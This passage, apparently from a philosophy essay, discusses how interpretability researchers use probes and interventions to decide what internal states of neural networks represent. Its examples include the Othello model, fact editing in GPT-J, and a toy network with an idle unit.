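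Harding's test for use is to reduce a state's information about Z, leave the state otherwise unchanged, and see whether the model does its task worse. The first step is difficult because nobody knows in advance how the later layers extract that information. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for those layers, and requires the intervention to make the predictions of every successful and plausible probe less certain. She suggests that plausible probes are small and probably linear.

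The second step is difficult because one state can carry information about several properties. To complete "The man with the children … at us" with "waves" rather than "wave", BERT may use information about both which nouns are singular and the sentence's syntactic structure. If an intervention meant to remove the first kind of information also damages the second, we can't tell from a wrong verb which kind BERT was using. Harding therefore requires that probes for the other properties produce roughly the same results after the intervention as before it.

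For Harding, a state is incorrect if it leads the later layers, working as usual, to treat the input as having a property it lacks. This suggests how we might find out whether an error lies in the state or in the later layers, which we can't tell from the output alone. If a researcher replaces the state for "waltzes" with one typical of nouns and BERT then accepts the sentence, this is some evidence that the later layers were working properly and the original state was wrong.

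We can't tell from a successful repair alone which part was at fault. The tired driver who missed her turning would have turned in the right place if we had raised her cells' firing rate at Brook, or if we had rewired her brain to respond to the lower rate.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, also relies on information and use, but as principles that determine what a state represents. On an information principle, a state represents what it correlates with under suitable conditions, for example during training. On a use principle, it represents X roughly when it drives further processing and behaviour *directed at X*. This requires more than a causal effect, and is close to O'Brien's idea of behaving selectively towards an object. Chalmers says that information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, while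 use often leaves several contents possible, so theories increasingly appeal to both. He thinks a theory of content should allow for misrepresentation, but he does not treat the possibility of misrepresentation as something that determines content.

He illustrates the limits of use with a 2022 experiment by Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They found a middle layer that seemed crucial to this answer and retrained it to produce "Rome". The edited model also told people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, which fits the new content. But it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed the tower was in Rome would probably have done both, so it is unclear whether the edit changed anything as general as a belief about the tower.

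Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, makes this kind of generality part of his account. He says that an internal state represents a feature if it meets four conditions:

1. The state carries information about the feature.
2. The system can exploit this information.
3. Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that would survive small changes in the circumstances.
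4. The state plays a role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

Yetman thinks these conditions are jointly sufficient, and leaves open whether they are all necessary. They are meant to exclude a system that merely looks up stored answers. He doesn't think behaviour alone can show that a system has representations. In his example, Maha collects her children from school by a route she has never taken. She may have used a map, but she may also have tried every road, or habitually turned right in a town where that happens to work.

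Yetman leaves out misrepresentation because he thinks accuracy doesn't by itself explain success. Someone who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a driver who stays on the highways will do well with a map that gets only the highways right. But both examples assume that a map *can* be accurate or inaccurate, which is all Harding's criterion requires.

He also treats a successful simple probe as evidence that the network can exploit the information, since a more sophisticated system can presumably use whatever a simpler one can. The toy network is a counterexample. A simple probe can read the information from its second unit, h₂, but the output unit doesn't receive it. Yetman's account still gives the right answer about h₂, because h₂ plays no role in the mechanism. But the example shows that a probe alone can't establish what a network is able to exploit.

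### The Othello model

The best-known attempt to combine probes with interventions uses Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs on 64 squares and turn over each other's discs. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or any description of the board. According to Yetman, up to 99.99 per cent of its moves were legal. When they trained it on games that left out a quarter of the possible lines of play, 99.98 per cent of its moves in ordinary games were still legal, so it could hardly have been recalling memorised sequences.

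The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, report an error rate of only 1.7 per cent. They explain that this doesn't show that the model represents the board, because its activations might preserve only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned enough about Othello during training to work out the board from those moves.

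In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues made this explanation less plausible by showing that a linear probe, which can do little computation of its own, could recover the board state if it sorted the squares into "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty". They also changed the model's activations to flip a single square from "yours" to "mine" or the reverse, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

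This is much better evidence than a change in output alone, because the new moves suit the new board. The model's moves depend on its activations much as the driver's belief about Brook depends on the gap between two dots. The researchers could also change one square at a time, as we would expect with a map-like representation.

The experiment doesn't settle what the activations are about, though. The model never dealt with a physical board, so we might say they are only about patterns in lists of moves. Harding avoids this question by specifying the model's task before asking what the model represents, and Yetman doesn't take a position on it.

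Nanda and colleagues also found that, late in a game, the model often computes its next move before it computes the board. Nearly every empty square is a legal move by then, so the model can choose a move without using the board. A probe might still read the board from a later layer, where it is computed too late to affect the move. So an encoding that affects the model's move in one position may have no effect in another. If each state needs its own interpreter, the late board states may lack one. Millikan would instead ask what such states did in the past that explains why training preserved them, so a few states with no current effect wouldn't be a problem for her account.

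### When probes and interventions disagree

More recent experiments have found states like h₂ in networks that nobody designed to have them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes vision transformers that count the objects in a picture. A vision transformer divides a picture into regions and keeps a separate group of activations, called a *token*, for each one. In the final layer, probes could accurately read the number of objects from the objects' tokens. But replacing these tokens with others, a technique called *patching*, no longer changed the network's answers.

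In the middle layers, by contrast, they found that patching the tokens for the objects changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the number of objects. Perhaps each token indicated only that there was something in its patch of the image, and later layers computed the total. Each token would then affect the count without representing it.

A probe may also succeed by detecting something other than what its designer intended. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying networks, gives the example of a probe that seems to detect a word's part of speech but actually detects how common the word is. Yetman describes a test by Levinstein and Herrmann, who trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using the activations of the language model LLaMA. The probes did well on the original statements, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated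 versions, in some cases below chance, so they had probably detected something that merely correlated with truth in the original examples.

Even when a probe reads the right property, it may rely on different features from those the model uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this on Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that describes a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. This let them remove some features and leave the rest alone.

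| Features removed | Changed the model's output |
|---|---|
| Features that the probe shares with the model | Up to 27% |
| The same number of features that only the probe relies on | 6% |
| The same number of random features | 1% |

The feature rankings for the probe and the model overlapped by only about 12 per cent. Removing the features that only the probe relied on disturbed mainly the probe's own reading. The model's text remained coherent throughout, so the changes in the first row weren't just the result of damage to the model. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the probe's weights alone don't reveal which features the model uses.

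An intervention that has little effect is harder to interpret. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used probes to predict which animal a language model would name in its next sentence. For a version of Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters, the probes scored between 0.6 and 0.7, where 1 is perfect, in every layer but the first. In nearly all the probed models, the researchers then intervened on the features the probes had found. In general, the interventions produced the intended animal less than 10 per cent of the time and changed the output at all less than 30 per cent of the time.

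The models may use more of what the probes can read than these results suggest because, as Yetman points out, an effect can have several causes, each of which would have been enough. If a grease fire and a bolt of lightning burn down a house together, either one alone would have burned it down. The same thing happens in the toy network if we change it so that both hidden units compute *r* − *b* and the output is their sum. Both units contribute to the output of 1.2 for a red card, but removing either one leaves 0.6, so the answer is still "red".

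Yetman replies that we can run a network again on the same input and remove different parts each time, which we can't do with a house. That is true, but even 100 units give us 4,950 pairs to test, and a back-up may involve more than two units. So an intervention that has no effect is good evidence that the network doesn't use a state only if we have looked for back-ups. We can be sure that the original network doesn't use h₂ because we can see that its connection has a weight of 0.

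Use can also be a matter of degree. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) concerns models that answer questions about recorded speech. At a late layer, probes could recover more about the speaker's tone of voice than the models' answers reflected. To test whether this information had no influence on the answers or just too little, the researchers shifted the state in the direction that separates, for example, happy recordings from sad ones. The answers changed accordingly, so the information about tone was more like a version of h₂ with a weight of 0.05 than one with a weight of 0.

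On a triadic account, a small effect can still be an interpretation. A driver who reads the map but mostly trusts her own sense of direction has still read it. We can tell whether she is interpreting the map by how her beliefs change with it, while the size of the effect measures how much she relies on it.

### Did the intervention remove the information?

Harding's test for use works only if the intervention reduces the information that the later layers could read, and an intervention can easily fail to do this. Suppose that two activations are (1, 1) whenever a text is French and (−1, −1) whenever it is English, and that a probe identifies the language from the first number. If we set the first number to 0, the activations become (0, 1) for French and (0, −1) for English. The probe now fails because it reads 0 every time, but a new probe can still identify the language every time from the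 second number.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports this result for real language models. The researchers estimated the directions in which the activations differed between languages, and removed them with the formula

h′ = h − λUUᵀh,

where the columns of U are the directions to remove, and λ is how much of them to remove, with 1 removing them completely. In the small example, U is the single direction (1, 0). The accuracy of the original probe fell almost to chance in some cases, while a newly trained one stayed close to perfect. The original probe also did much worse in several models after the researchers removed directions that they had found without using any information about which language was which. So its failure didn't even show that they had found the right directions.

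*Refit the Probe* (2026) therefore recommends training a new probe on the altered activations before concluding anything from an intervention. If the new probe succeeds and the model's behaviour hasn't changed, we have learned very little, because the model may still be using the information that the intervention left intact.

*Beyond Accuracy* also shows why measuring a change in performance isn't enough. After some interventions, the models solved more mathematical problems, but these gains usually came when the models stopped answering in the requested language. Someone who counted only correct answers would have missed the effect on language use, which was the property in question, and might have concluded that information about language had been interfering with the models' reasoning.

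### States that no input produces

An intervention may also put a network into a state that it never enters by itself. The effect of the intervention may then be no evidence of how the network normally works.

We can see this by adding a third unit to the original toy network. The new unit, *g*, takes its input from the other two and is active only when h₂ exceeds h₁ by more than 1.6:

g = max(0, h₂ − h₁ − 1.6).

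The output is now h₁ + 4g. h₂ exceeds h₁ by 0.9 for a red card and by 1.5 for a blue card, so *g* is 0 for every card and the answers are the same as before. A researcher shows the network a blue card and changes h₂ from 0.9 to 1.5, its value for red cards. The difference between h₂ and h₁ rises to 2.1, so *g* becomes 0.5. The output becomes −0.6 + 4 × 0.5 = 1.4, and the network answers "red".

The value of h₂ has never made a difference to the answer for any actual card, although two results look like excellent evidence that the network uses it to tell colours apart. A probe can read colour from h₂, and changing h₂ from its blue value to its red value changes the answer from "blue" to "red". The answer changes because the researcher created a combination, −0.6 with 1.5, that no card produces, and so activated a part of the network that is otherwise idle.

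Using values that occur naturally isn't enough, because 1.5 is normal by itself but not in this combination. The researcher could avoid the artificial combination by replacing both hidden values with those from a red card. The network would then output "red" in the ordinary way, but she wouldn't know which unit was responsible. Replacing more of the state makes the result more natural, but she learns less about any one part.

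Some interventions are plainly unnatural. Yetman describes an experiment on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet in which Templeton and colleagues fixed a feature connected with the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its original activation. The model then mentioned the bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have, and identified itself as the bridge. This is evidence about what the feature is connected with, but weaker evidence about what it does at ordinary strength, because the model may respond differently to such a high activation.

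The study of speech recordings in *Represented but Ignored* includes a check for this problem. Besides shifting the state along an artificial average direction, the researchers replaced it with a state produced by a different recording. This supported the same conclusion in tests on four models, so the effect didn't depend on the artificial direction. The replacement state was still surrounded by activations from the original recording, a combination that might never occur naturally. But the result is more convincing than it would be if only one of the methods supported it.

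Biologists have the same problem when they change what an animal sees instead of its internal states. In studies that Baker and colleagues discuss, frogs apparently respond to moving cardboard shapes as they do to worms. This suggests that the frogs rely only on features that the cardboard shares with worms, unless, as Baker and colleagues note, they use different mechanisms in such unnatural situations.

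Once we know about the idle part of the toy network, it poses no difficulty for someone who requires an actual interpretation. That part has never responded to a card, so h₂ has never represented a card's colour to the network. The idle part is more of a problem for an account based on dispositions, such as O'Brien's, because the network would answer "red" if h₁ were −0.6 and h₂ were 1.5. O'Brien would have to count only what the network would do in circumstances that cards can bring about. Otherwise, what the network's states represent would depend partly on an effect that only a researcher can produce, even when no researcher is intervening.
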